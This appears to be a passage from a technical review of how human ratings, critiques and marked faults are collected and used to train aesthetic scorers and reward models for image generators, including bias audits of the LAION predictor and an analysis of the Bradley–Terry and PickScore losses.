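The first version of Stable Diffusion used a cut-off of 5. Researchers often use the much smaller 6.5 subset to fine-tune image models or build new datasets. Some also measure quality by the share of a model's outputs that score above 6.5.

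The number of images falls so steeply as the minimum score rises that small scoring errors have a large effect at high minimums. Raising the minimum from 6.25 to 6.5 removes about four fifths of the remaining images. If the predictor scored one style a quarter of a point too low, and that style's scores fell off at the same rate, the 6.5 subset would lose about four fifths of its images in that style. With a minimum of 5, the same error would exclude about a third.

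Papers give very different figures for the amount of human data behind "the LAION predictor", partly because the predictor has two main versions and partly because the papers count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 4,000 or 5,000 | SAC ratings behind V1 |
| 176,000 | SAC ratings behind V2 |
| About 441,000 | Schuhmann's V2 figures added up: 176,000 SAC ratings, 15,000 logos and 250,000 AVA photographs |
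| 428,632 | Rated images behind V2, as Taylor and colleagues counted them |
| About 54 million | Individual votes behind V2, nearly all from AVA |

Schuhmann's announcement gives 5,000 ratings for V1, but LAION's page for the V1 dataset gives 4,000, on a scale from 0 to 10. He also reports 15,000 logos, while Taylor and colleagues count 26,730, possibly because LAION-Logos kept growing after the announcement. Unofficial variants also exist, and camenduru's copy of the code, *improved-aesthetic-predictor*, includes models whose file names mention AVA and logos but not SAC.

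The two versions also produce different scores, so a cut-off means little unless the version is stated. According to LAION, V1 scored about 326 million English-captioned images at 6 or above, roughly 15% of those it scored. V2 scored 12 million at that level. LAION therefore used minimum scores of 7 and 8 for its V1 subsets.

### Ratings on different scales

DPChallenge members rate how good a photograph is as a contest entry, and the three entries with the highest average scores win ribbons. The scores therefore work well for ranking entries to the same contest, but are much less suitable for comparing entries to different contests, such as "Skyscape" and "Fear".

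Murray and colleagues found signs that a contest's theme affects the votes. Contest averages cluster around 5.5, the middle of the scale, but "At Rest" averaged 4.75, "Despair" 4.79 and "Fear" 4.80. They concluded that sad or subdued themes push votes down. Photographers may also find such themes hard and enter weaker pictures. Who enters clearly matters, since two of the five contests with the highest averages were open only to previous winners. Either way, a model trained on the raw averages can learn to score gloomy pictures lower.

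The brief also seems to influence voters. Of the 20 contests with the least disagreement among voters, 11 let photographers choose any subject. When a brief is specific, voters probably disagree about how well each entry fits it. The predictor receives only the photograph, so it can't distinguish an entry that scored lower for missing the brief from one that voters found less beautiful.

SAC and LAION-Logos have no themes, and their raters scored each image on its own. Taylor and colleagues call these ratings absolute and AVA's ratings relative. But raters still need some standard. A volunteer who had just seen twenty failed images from a 2022 generator might well give a 7 to an image that would get a 4 in a photography contest.

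The scores also differ in spread. Averages over hundreds of votes rarely reach the ends of the scale, and 99.77% of AVA's photographs average between 2 and 8, whereas a single SAC rating can be a 1 or a 10. Nearly all the training labels of 9 or 10 must therefore come from generated images and logos, where the label is usually one person's opinion. Rescaling the three datasets to the same mean and spread would not fix this, because it would treat contest photographs, early generated images and logos as equally attractive on average.

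### What averaging hides

Suppose ten people rate two images. All ten give the first a 5, while five give the second a 2 and five give it an 8. Both images average 5, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0 for the first and 9 for the second. Nobody much likes or dislikes the first image, while half the raters would want more images like the second.

A cut-off applied to accurate averages would treat these images the same. A cut-off of 6.5 would remove both, although half the raters scored the second well above 6.5. If every rater gives an image either 2 or 8, at least three quarters of them must give it 8 for it to pass. A high cut-off on an average therefore tends to remove images that people disagree about, somewhat as HPDv3's agreement filter does.

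A photograph's average score can hide disagreement among voters. One entry to a contest called "Faceless" averaged 5.46 with a variance of 5.27, so votes typically fell about 2.3 points from the mean. Judging by the comments, many voters found it funny and others may have found it rude. Murray and colleagues looked at more examples and found that, among photographs with similar averages, those that divided voters more tended to have unconventional subjects or techniques. They published the full distribution of votes for every photograph for this reason, but the predictor's training uses only the mean. Most images in SAC and LAION-Logos have only one rater each, so their ratings can't show disagreement.

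Averaging is reasonable for a developer who wants images that most people find pleasant, and the predictor's documentation, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, defines the score as how much people like an image on average. Using the score as a general measure of quality is a problem, because a low score can mean that an image is bad, that people disagree about it, or that it is unlike anything the raters saw.

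### The audit by Taylor and colleagues

Taylor and colleagues examined what V2 selects in practice. They studied the captions and sources of images that LAION had filtered with it, and ran the predictor on two art collections with detailed records: 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, and 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of visual art. They mostly compared images scoring above and below 6.5. They also inspected by eye a random sample of 97 images from across the range of scores.

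#### Captions in LAION's data

For the captions, they calculated how much more or less often a term appears in the 6.5 subset than chance would predict, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = log(share of captions with the term in the 6.5 subset ÷ share in the whole dataset).

A positive value means that the filter selects such captions more often than average. Of the identity terms tested, "woman" or "women" had the highest value. The filter selected captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people less often than average. Mentions of Hindus, Buddhists and Christians had higher values than mentions of Jews and Muslims, and mentions of Asian and African people had higher values than mentions of Latin American, Caucasian or European people.

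"Woman" or "women" appears in 15,706 captions, or about 2.5% of the subset. "Gay" or "gays" appears in 102, "lesbian" or "lesbians" in 20, and "transgender" or "transgenders" in 9. "Non-binary" doesn't appear at all. Fine-tuning a model on this subset would therefore use very few images whose captions mention these identities.

LAION took its captions from the alternative text on web pages, which often leaves out the people in a picture, so they are only a rough guide to what an image shows. Taylor and colleagues point out that captions rarely mention that someone is white, so the low value for "Caucasian" is weak evidence of how the predictor scores white people. The search for "white" or "whites" also matches the colour, so many of its 9,617 captions may describe dresses, walls or black-and-white photographs.

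The comparison by caption also doesn't separate the effect of who is pictured from the effect of the type of image. Shops and stock-photo sites supply much of LAION's data, while the 6.5 subset draws more heavily on sites where artists and photographers show their own work, such as DeviantArt and 500px. If "men" appears mostly in captions for product photographs and "woman" mostly in captions for portraits, the predictor could produce this result just by scoring portraits higher than product photographs. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare portraits of men with similar portraits of women.

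The comparison also doesn't show everything that filtering removed, because its baseline includes only images that scored at least 4.5. That leaves out about half of LAION's English-captioned images. And the results for a cut-off of 6.5 don't directly describe the training data for Stable Diffusion's first version, which used a cut-off of 5.

#### The museum collection

Only 177 of the museum's 249,351 images, or 0.07%, scored 6.5 or more. The results for nine of its nineteen departments show how uneven the scores were:

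| Department | Images | Median score | At 6 or more | At 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
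| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates Western and Japanese art above art from the rest of the world. The top 177 works fit that conclusion. They include 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Hokusai and Hiroshige, two Japanese printmakers known for their landscapes, made 55 of the 177. No image from the departments of African, Islamic, Egyptian or ancient West Asian art reached 6.5.

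But the medium seems to explain much of this regional gap. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median score as the art of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, which is also Western, has the lowest median. These departments hold many three-dimensional objects, which the predictor scores from the museum's photographs. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may account for part of the gap. A better test of region would compare works in the same medium with similar subjects, such as Persian and European paintings of similar scenes.

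The cause matters less for the image model. Filtering with a cut-off of 6 would remove every image in the African, Ancient American and Oceanian department, even if the predictor has no regional preference.

#### WikiArt

The museum set has only 865 images of modern and contemporary art, so Taylor and colleagues added WikiArt. The preference for realistic scenes is very clear there. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images that scored 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored that high, and neither did any of the 479 pictures by Dalí. Only one of Picasso's 762 did.

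Two painters of Paris-style street scenes scored far higher. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of Edouard Cortès's 214 pictures and 168 of Antoine Blanchard's 170. Of all 4,602 cityscapes, 539 (11.7%) reached 6.5, but if WikiArt files all of both painters' work under cityscapes, the rate without them is 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes (3.8%). The higher rate for cityscapes may therefore be mostly due to the predictor's high scores for these two painters' style.

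Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score would be better described as a measure of photorealism. The WikiArt results fit a slightly broader description, which is that high-scoring works show a recognisable scene or person. Impressionist paintings have a median score of 5.89, close to the 5.87 for Realist ones, and Hokusai prints also score highly although they don't look like photographs.

They also argue that the predictor reproduces a "male gaze", the habit in Western art of depicting women for the pleasure of male viewers, based on the result for captions that mention women. The WikiArt figures are evidence against this, since only 3 of 1,923 nude paintings reached 6.5, compared with 693 of 14,112 portraits. A preference for portraits would be consistent with both results.

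#### Where the preferences come from

Taylor and colleagues trace these preferences to the training data, which has many photographs and mostly Western raters. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by retraining the predictor on different data. The associations that CLIP learned from web data could also be responsible. Running the variants trained without SAC on the same art would be an easy way to see how much the generated images and their raters matter. The audit also has no human ratings of the artworks, so it can't show whether a broad group of people would rate the low-scoring works higher than the predictor does.

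### Do newer scorers fix this?

Newer datasets cover more kinds of images and use more expert raters. *ArtiMuse* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve earlier datasets with its own, ArtiMuse-10K. Most of the earlier datasets contain only photographs, and professionals annotated only one. ArtiMuse-10K has 10,000 images, including graphic design, 3D design, AI-generated images, photography, painting and calligraphy. Professionals with at least three years of experience gave each image an overall score and written comments on eight aspects.

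This addresses the narrow range of images, and to some extent the lone amateur rater. It does less about averaging. The ArtiMuse model assigns a probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to every whole-number score *i* from 0 to 100, and then reports

score = Σ *i* × *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

which is again a mean. A model that put half its probability on 20 and half on 80 would report 50, the same as one that was sure of 50. Even the probabilities are not a record of disagreement, because each training image has a single target score.

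*UniPercept* (2025) treats beauty, technical quality, and structure and texture as three separate categories. This helps developers remove blurred images without also removing unfashionable ones, but it doesn't show whose idea of beauty the aesthetic score represents.

The most direct comparison of these scorers comes from Baidu, a Chinese technology company with its own scorer to promote. Its *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) compares four models on ERIA-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 images that Baidu built to resemble what developers encounter in practice. About 49% of the images are ordinary photographs, and most of the rest are illustrations, posters, web images and film photographs. The rank correlations with human labels were 0.29 for the LAION predictor, 0.43 for ArtiMuse, 0.45 for UniPercept and 0.74 for Baidu's own ERNIE-Image-Aes.

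Instead of giving scores, Baidu's raters saw two images at a time and picked the more attractive one. The comparisons formed a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs images that have done about equally well so far, and the results put each image in a tier from 1 to 10. This avoids a common problem with scores, that a rater's idea of a 6 drifts during a session. But a tier still depends on the other images in the tournament, much as an AVA vote depends on the contest. Each rater completed a separate tournament on a subset of the images, because combining several people's choices in one tournament gave inconsistent results. Those inconsistencies could well be differences in taste.

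This benchmark strongly favours Baidu, which fine-tuned ArtiMuse on its own annotations and screened its raters with a test of aesthetic judgement. The ERIA-1K raters had backgrounds in art, design or photography, many from Chinese art schools. The increase from 0.43 to 0.74 is good evidence that ArtiMuse can learn Baidu's standard, but weak evidence that this standard is fairer or more widely shared than the others. An independent test with different raters would be more informative.

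Baidu also found that the LAION predictor scores AI-generated images, anime and casual snapshots too highly, and that two other rivals, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, favour black-and-white photographs. Its published examples are a handful of images it chose itself, so they don't show how common these faults are. Baidu attributes the LAION predictor's behaviour to training data from communities that make AI images. This is true of V1, but about 60% of V2's training images are photographs.

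Baidu complains that ArtiMuse gives high scores to amateur photographs of people dancing in public parks. Baidu says most human evaluators would not find these pictures distinguished. That may be true, but the people in them might rate them higher. Baidu uses ERNIE-Image-Aes to filter and weight the training data for its image model, so such pictures now appear less often in that data because of its screened raters' taste.

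Some datasets are designed to capture individual taste. PARA contains about 31,000 photographs, and researchers use it to predict how a particular person would rate an image. *AesBiasBench* (2025) uses PARA to test general-purpose multimodal models for bias by gender, age and education when they judge images. PARA contains only photographs, so it cannot show whether people's tastes differ in the same way for generated images.

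## What do written critiques and marked-up errors add?

Written critiques and itemised feedback record the reasons for a judgement, which an aesthetic score leaves out. The main collections of critiques come from photography forums, where members write them for each other rather than for a dataset.

### Critiques from photography forums

Vera Nieto, Celona and Fernandez-Labrador (2022), in *Understanding Aesthetics with Language*, built the Reddit Photo Critique Dataset (RPCD) from r/photocritique, a Reddit community where photographers post pictures and ask for feedback. They downloaded 168,222 posts and 731,772 comments from May 2009 to February 2022, then filtered them in three steps:

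1. They kept only direct replies to a post, because the community's rules require these to be critiques. This left 284,426 comments.
2. They removed posts that had no comments or whose image was no longer online, which left 103,190 posts.
3. They removed corrupted and placeholder images.

The result is 73,965 images with 219,790 comments, or about three per image. Comments average 49 words, and the longest has 1,286.

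Vera Nieto and colleagues ran clustering software on a sample of 100,000 comments to find out what people discuss. More than 43,000 fell into a group that shared little except words like "and" and "the". The next largest groups were about women's faces and hair, trees and crooked horizons, animals, skies, and cropping. Smaller groups covered camera settings. Much of the discussion is therefore about what is in the picture, so a model trained on these comments will learn about subjects as well as photographic technique.

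The older Photo Critique Captioning Dataset (PCCD) comes from GuruShots, a website that used to offer professional critiques. It is small, but it includes numerical ratings and sorts comments by aspect, such as composition, focus, or colour and lighting. Several larger datasets use comments from DPChallenge, the contest site where AVA's ratings came from. AVA-Comments contains every comment on AVA's photographs, AVA-Captions contains only the more useful ones, and DPC-Captions contains comments that are each automatically assigned to one of five aspects.

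*The Photographer's Eye* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also started from DPChallenge, but used a language model to merge all the comments on each photograph into one critique. The resulting dataset, PhotoCritique, has 450,000 photographs with one critique each. It also includes 1.9 million question-and-answer samples and 250,000 multiple-choice questions that language models wrote from the same material.

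| Collection | Images | Comments | Mean words per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA-Comments | 253,961 | 3,601,761 | 14.6 |
| DPC-Captions | 117,132 | 208,926 | 24.5 |
| PCCD | 4,235 | 29,645 | 41.1 |
| RPCD | 73,965 | 219,790 | 49.1 |
| PhotoCritique | 450,000 | 450,000 merged critiques | 65.2, including the question-and-answer samples |

Vera Nieto and colleagues got the DPC-Captions figures by running the dataset's published code. The dataset's own paper reports 154,384 images and 2,427,483 comments, more than eleven times as many.

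Vera Nieto and colleagues also claim that RPCD has the most informative comments, with an average score of 78.6 against 73.0 for PCCD and 32.4 for AVA-Comments. Their formula adds up points for words and word pairs, with more points for rarer ones, so a longer comment nearly always scores higher. Dividing each average by the mean comment length reverses the order, with about 1.6 points per word for RPCD, 1.8 for PCCD and 2.2 for AVA-Comments. This rough check suggests that RPCD's comments score higher mostly because they are longer.

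PhotoCritique's merged text is easier to train on than raw comments, which include a lot of chatter. Qi and colleagues also note that it reflects the views of over 107,000 photographers and enthusiasts, whereas earlier datasets relied on a few dozen annotators. But merging hides how those people disagreed. One of the paper's example photographs has 64 comments. If thirty people want a tighter crop and ten like the empty space, a single critique will either favor one view or be vague. The language model also merged the comments without access to the photographs. A second, smaller model rejected critiques that contained too little about aesthetics, but it used only the text, so it could not catch false statements about the picture.

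### Who comments, and on what

Forum critiques are about photographs, so some of their advice, such as changing the shutter speed, doesn't apply to generated images. Photographs also rarely contain the faults typical of generated images, such as hands with six fingers, so a model can't learn much about those faults from these comments.

The commenters are mostly English-speaking hobbyists. No demographic figures exist for r/photocritique itself, but Vera Nieto and colleagues cite statistics for Reddit as a whole, where 61% of users are men, 48% are in the United States and 64% are between 18 and 29. They warn that RPCD reflects a Western idea of beauty.

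Photographers also choose which pictures to post. Those asking for critique probably pick ones they care about and think they can improve, which leaves out most casual snapshots. Those on DPChallenge pick ones that might win, and many comments there are about the contest. The topics of AVA's comment clusters include congratulations, ribbons, final scores and the photograph's title.

Politeness also affects written critiques. DPChallenge members can vote without commenting, and Vera Nieto and colleagues suspect that people mostly comment when they have something nice to say. Reddit's rules call for criticism, and the tone there is more mixed. But readers can upvote critiques they agree with or enjoy reading, so a researcher who keeps only the top comments also selects for popularity.

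The people writing these comments usually have no prompt to compare the picture with. On r/photocritique, the closest equivalent is the photographer's description, which often explains what the picture was meant to achieve. Vera Nieto and colleagues discarded these descriptions. Keeping them would have let researchers study whether critics judge a picture differently when they know what the photographer intended.

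### From a critique to a preference

Vera Nieto and colleagues wanted to rank RPCD's images, which have no ratings. They used a language model trained on Twitter posts to estimate the probability that a comment is negative, neutral or positive, and computed

score = *p*<sub>positive</sub> + ½ × *p*<sub>neutral</sub>.

A purely negative comment scores 0, a neutral one 0.5 and a positive one 1. An image's score is the average over its comments.

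Suppose two people comment on each image of the baker who should be holding three loaves. The comments and probabilities here are invented.

| Image | Comment | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Lovely warm light and a good face, but he has two loaves. Give him another." | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| A | "The prompt says three loaves." | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
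| B | "The count is right, but the light is flat and the left hand has six fingers." | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | "Great, exactly what the prompt asks for!" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Image A averages 0.55 and image B averages 0.60, so the derived preference is B over A. Each step loses something:

- **Comment to probabilities.** The loaves, the light, the extra finger and the suggested correction all disappear, and only the tone is left.
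- **Probabilities to score.** A comment that is equally likely to be positive or negative scores 0.5, the same as a neutral remark about the lens.
- **Scores to average.** B's two critics are 0.70 apart and A's are 0.30 apart, but the averages don't show this.
- **Averages to preference.** The size of the gap disappears, as it does in any pairwise preference.

The final label also isn't based on anyone comparing A with B. The person who wrote the first comment on each image might well have picked A, but B wins because one enthusiastic person commented on it.

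Tone is an unreliable guide to quality. "Straighten the horizon" and "Gorgeous! Maybe straighten the horizon?" give the same advice but would get quite different scores if rated by tone.

Vera Nieto and colleagues tested the method on the two datasets that have both comments and ratings. The rank correlation between sentiment and human scores was 0.64 for AVA and 0.61 for PCCD. They call the sentiment score a trustworthy approximation, which seems too generous, because their examples include AVA photographs that all averaged 5 out of 10 but had sentiment scores from 0.39 to 0.98. RPCD's sentiment scores are probably noisier than AVA's, since RPCD has three comments per photograph to average and AVA has about 14.

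Another reason to doubt these scores is that image models predict them poorly. The best network Vera Nieto and colleagues tried reached a rank correlation of 0.79 with AVA's ratings, but only 0.25 with RPCD's sentiment scores. RPCD's photographs may be harder to judge, but its scores may also depend heavily on who commented.

### How much do critics of the same photograph agree?

In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) compared critiques by people with critiques by multimodal models, which take both images and text as input. From RPCD's test posts, they kept 1,227 with enough text from the photographer and at least three critiques by other people, and used the three most upvoted critiques of each post. Eight open models and GPT-5.5 each wrote three critiques of every photograph. The main prompt included the post's title and text and asked for 50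 to 150 words.

The researchers measured the similarity between each model critique and all three human critiques, kept the highest value, and averaged these values. To measure how much people differ, they put each human critique in the model critique's place and compared it with the other two.

One of their four measures converts each critique into a vector and takes the cosine similarity, which mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same topics. They also gave models the wrong photograph, or none, while leaving the title and text in place:

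| Critique compared with the human ones | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Another person's | 0.514 |
| GPT-5.5's, with the right photograph | 0.651 |
| GPT-5.5's, with no photograph | 0.579 |
| GPT-5.5's, with the wrong photograph | 0.541 |

By this measure, GPT-5.5 matches the human critics better without seeing the photograph than they match each other. The human figure covers all 1,227 posts, while the others cover 500. The comparison slightly disadvantages people because each human critique has only two others to match instead of three, but Ghiasvand and colleagues found that correcting for this did not change their conclusions. Text that mentions many likely topics evidently scores well on this measure. On a stricter measure based on shared wording, people scored 0.147 and the models scored between 0.128 and 0.147.

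Two human annotators also compared 150 pairs of critiques, one by a person and one by a model, and rated how similar each pair was in substance. The average rating was 2.59 out of 5, between "mostly different" and "half similar". The annotators gave the same rating to only 31.8% of pairs and came within one point of each other on 73.6%. People therefore disagree about how similar two critiques are, as well as about what is wrong with a photograph.

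People comment on fewer aspects of an image than models do, which is the clearest difference between their critiques. The human critiques averaged 54 words, and 48% mentioned composition, 23% lighting and 10.5% mood. GPT-5.5's critiques averaged 116 words, and 99% mentioned composition, 78% lighting and 64% mood. These figures come from a keyword search that misses more in short, informal comments, so the real gaps are somewhat smaller. But models still covered more aspects than people when the researchers asked them for 30 to 60 words.

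When critics are this selective, it is often unclear what an omission from a critique means. If three commenters each mentioned lighting 23% of the time, independently of one another, 46% of photographs would have no comment on lighting.

A developer could get fuller coverage by using a model as the critic. Ghiasvand and colleagues asked four language models to judge which of two critiques would be more useful to the photographer, and the judges chose GPT-5.5's critique over a person's in 85% to 99% of pairs. They chose critiques from the two smallest models tested this way in 9% to 81% of pairs, depending on the judge. The human annotators rated only similarity, so the study doesn't show which critiques photographers would find more useful.

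### Marking faults on the image

Forms ask everyone the same questions, which avoids the problem of raters leaving things unmentioned. With text models, people can also rewrite a bad answer. Liang and colleagues note that correcting an image often takes editing skills and too much time, so for their dataset, RichHF-18K, they had raters mark the faults instead.

A rater first clicks on faulty regions and, separately, on regions that don't match the prompt. Each click covers a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height. The rater then clicks on the prompt words that the image fails to show, and finally rates plausibility (close to technical quality), match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality from 1 to 5. The software averages the three raters' clicks into a map. A region that only one rater marked stays on the map at a third of the full weight, whereas a majority vote would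 remove it.

The three raters for each image gave identical scores on about 25% of images and came within one point of each other on about 85%, which is a lenient test on a five-point scale. Liang and colleagues trained all 27 raters with written guidelines and examples. The images come from Pick-a-Pic and are mostly photorealistic. The researchers excluded non-English prompts and those with fewer than 3 or more than 20 words, so RichHF-18K has little information about how models handle long, detailed prompts.

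Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the raters' answers. Its predictions correlated with the human scores at 0.69 for plausibility, 0.60 for beauty and 0.47 for match to the prompt. It was much better at locating rendering faults (0.56) than regions that don't match the prompt (0.21). Raters had marked about 61% of the words it flagged, but it flagged only 34% of the words they marked.

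Liang and colleagues suggest that the labels for mismatched regions are noisy because it is unclear where to click when something is absent. For the baker's missing loaf, one rater might click on his arms, another might click on the two loaves, and a third might not click at all. Marking the word "three" is much clearer, but the model missed most marked words too, so unclear clicks can't fully explain its misses.

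To test whether such predictions are useful, the researchers fine-tuned Muse, an image model that works differently from Stable Diffusion. Muse generated eight images for each of 12,564 prompts, and for each prompt the researchers kept the image with the highest predicted plausibility if it passed a threshold. Six people compared the original and fine-tuned models on 100 new prompts. They judged the fine-tuned model's image more plausible in 52% of comparisons, about equally plausible in 31% and less plausible in 17%.

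This is a real improvement, and it carried over to a different kind of model. But the raters judged only plausibility, the same quality the researchers had selected for, so the images could have become duller or less faithful without this showing up in the test. The fine-tuning also used a single score per image and none of the marked regions. Liang and colleagues did use the regions to repair images, by turning the predicted fault map into a mask and having Muse repaint only the masked part. The published examples look better after repainting, but they didn't measure how often this works.

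### Rapidata's open dataset

Rapidata, a company that sells annotation, used the same kind of form with far more people. *Beyond Image Preferences* (Kuhlmann-Joergensen, 2025) reports 1.5 million annotations on 13,000 images from 152,684 people. At least 20 people rated each image for style, coherence and match to the prompt. Others selected the words in the prompt that the image didn't match and, if the image had low scores, marked up to three faulty points on it. The images are newer than those in RichHF-18K. Half come from six models, including Midjourney 5.2 and Imagen 3, and half from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

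With this many raters, the share who select a word can show how serious a mismatch is, which three raters can't do reliably. But the source is Rapidata's own announcement, which ends with instructions for ordering similar annotations. Rapidata claims there that having so many annotators around the world avoids bias, but doesn't give their countries or their rate of agreement. Annotators contributed about ten annotations each on average. Rapidata also weights the answers by a "trust score" based on each person's past performance, but doesn't explain in the announcement how it calculates the score.

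Kuhlmann-Joergensen acknowledges that mismatches are hard to mark. One image had one cat too few and an unwanted dog, and most people clicked on the dog in the foreground. In another, a toilet had the wrong colours, and three points could hardly cover all of it.

### A checklist of 61 questions

Zhang and colleagues had found with MHP's four questions that people's preferences depend on which quality they are judging. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) divided the judgments much more finely, into 61 yes-or-no questions about each image. They chose 18 aspects, defined several levels for each, and turned the levels into questions. For blur, one question might ask whether the image is sharp and another whether it is badly blurred. Trained annotators answered the questions for 48,000 images from ImageRewardDB, HPD v2 and Pick-a-Pic, giving about 3 million answers.

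VisionReward turns these answers into a score in two stages. A vision-language model first learns to answer the questions. The score for a new image is then

*R* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>61</sub>*x*<sub>61</sub>,

where *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the answer to question *i* is yes and 0 if it is no. Xu and colleagues fitted the weights to 44,000 human preferences between pairs of images. A developer can look up which answers raised an image's score and by how much, which is impossible with PickScore.

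The weights are easy to interpret but not neutral, because they come from preferences in HPD v2 and ImageRewardDB. Raters for those datasets were instructed to limit how much the prompt counts, so VisionReward has probably learned part of that rule. The weights are also the same for every image, as in the LAION predictor, so a deformed hand lowers the score as much in a crowd scene as in a close-up portrait.

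Annotators' answers were consistent 89.3% of the time, but people can often agree by chance on yes-or-no questions about rare faults. If 90% of the answers to a question are "no", two people answering at random in that proportion would agree 82% of the time. The answers were so lopsided that Xu and colleagues had to balance them before training, which left 97,680 answers about 40,743 images, or roughly 4% of the answers available for those images.

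VisionReward was about as accurate as simpler reward models. On HPD v2 it predicted 81.7% of human preferences, compared with 83.3% for HPSv2, the reward model trained on that dataset, and 79.8% for PickScore. On a new test of at most 500 image pairs, excluding ties, it was right 59.5% of the time and PickScore 57.6%, each with a sampling error of about 2 points. The checklist's main advantage is therefore that developers can inspect the score.

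### When does more detail help?

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested whether detailed feedback produces better reward models. Several of them had also worked on RichHF-18K. Nine people rated each of about 5,000 generated images on how satisfied they would be with it as a phone background, a T-shirt print or a slide illustration. The target for each image was the average of all its ratings.

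One reward model learned directly from overall ratings. The others, using the same approach as VisionReward, first predicted separate attributes and then combined them in a weighted sum. Eight attributes described the image, such as whether it was distorted, bright or funny, and four described how well it matched the prompt. The model trained only on overall ratings predicted the ratings of new images better than any of the others.

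Detailed human feedback may still be useful, because the attribute labels here came from other models rather than people. If those models judged "captivating" or "chaotic" differently from the human raters, the detailed reward models learned from poor labels. The attributes may also have been the wrong ones, or a weighted sum may have been too simple a way to combine them.

To separate these explanations, Collins and colleagues created artificial labels with a small decision tree, which classed each image as good or bad by checking whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes now did better than one trained only on the final labels. Adding the other image attributes made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used only those other attributes.

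The experiment's design favours detailed feedback, since the target was an exact function of the attribute labels. There is no known list of what real raters care about. The result still shows that a form with the wrong questions can be worse than no form, a risk that an open-ended critique avoids.

Collins and colleagues also had people compare images chosen by the two kinds of reward model. Overall, people preferred the simple model's image 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure about the rest. An overall comparison took 52.7 seconds on average, while comparing the images on all eight attributes took about 186 seconds. For "chaotic", "disturbing" and "funny", people were unsure at least 73% of the time, and those three questions took up 30% of the 186 seconds.

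## What can a training method learn from each kind of label?

A training method uses a rule to turn labels into changes to a model's weights, so the model can't learn from any information the rule ignores. For pairwise preferences, the rule nearly always starts from the Bradley–Terry model.

### The Bradley–Terry model and PickScore's loss

Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey of this kind of training, write the model as

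P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*c*, A) − *r*(*c*, B)),

where *c* is the prompt, *r* is a score that nobody observes directly, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

PickScore's loss does this and also makes use of ties. Kirstain and colleagues write each label as two numbers: [1, 0] if the user chose the first image, [0, 1] if she chose the second, and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. The model's scores *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> give a predicted probability for each image,

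*q*<sub>1</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*s*<sub>2</sub></sup>), *q*<sub>2</sub> = 1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>,

which is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. The loss measures how far the prediction is from the label *p*:

loss = *p*<sub>1</sub>(log *p*<sub>1</sub> − log *q*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(log *p*<sub>2</sub> − log *q*<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose PickScore gives image A a score 2 higher than image B. The loss is 0.13 if the user chose A, 2.13 if she chose B, and 0.43 if she called it a tie. For a tie, the loss reaches zero only when the two scores are equal, so training on ties moves the scores closer together.

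When PickScore is trained on a pair of images, one vote for each image has the same effect on the weights as two ties. The labels [1, 0] and [0, 1] have the same sum as two labels of [0.5, 0.5], and the training update depends only on that sum. PickScore therefore can't learn to distinguish a pair that people disagree about from a pair where nobody has a preference.

A similar model, Plackett–Luce, is used for rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best image of the whole group, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, an image's chance of being picked is e<sup>*r*</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>*r*</sup> over the images still available. With two images, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

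### Two good images or two bad ones

Add any number *k* to the score of every image made for one prompt, and the model's predictions stay the same:

(*r*(*c*, A) + *k*) − (*r*(*c*, B) + *k*) = *r*(*c*, A) − *r*(*c*, B).

Pairwise comparisons can't show whether people liked both images or disliked both. Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores of 8 for image A and 7 for image B predict a 73% preference for A, and so do scores of −3 and −4, because only the difference matters. Ties and rankings have the same problem, since adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities in the Plackett–Luce model either.

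A reward model outputs a number for every image, so a developer can compare the score for an image of a baker with the score for an image of a harbour. But the labels don't constrain how those two scores compare. The result depends on the weights the model inherited from CLIP and on how training happened to change them.

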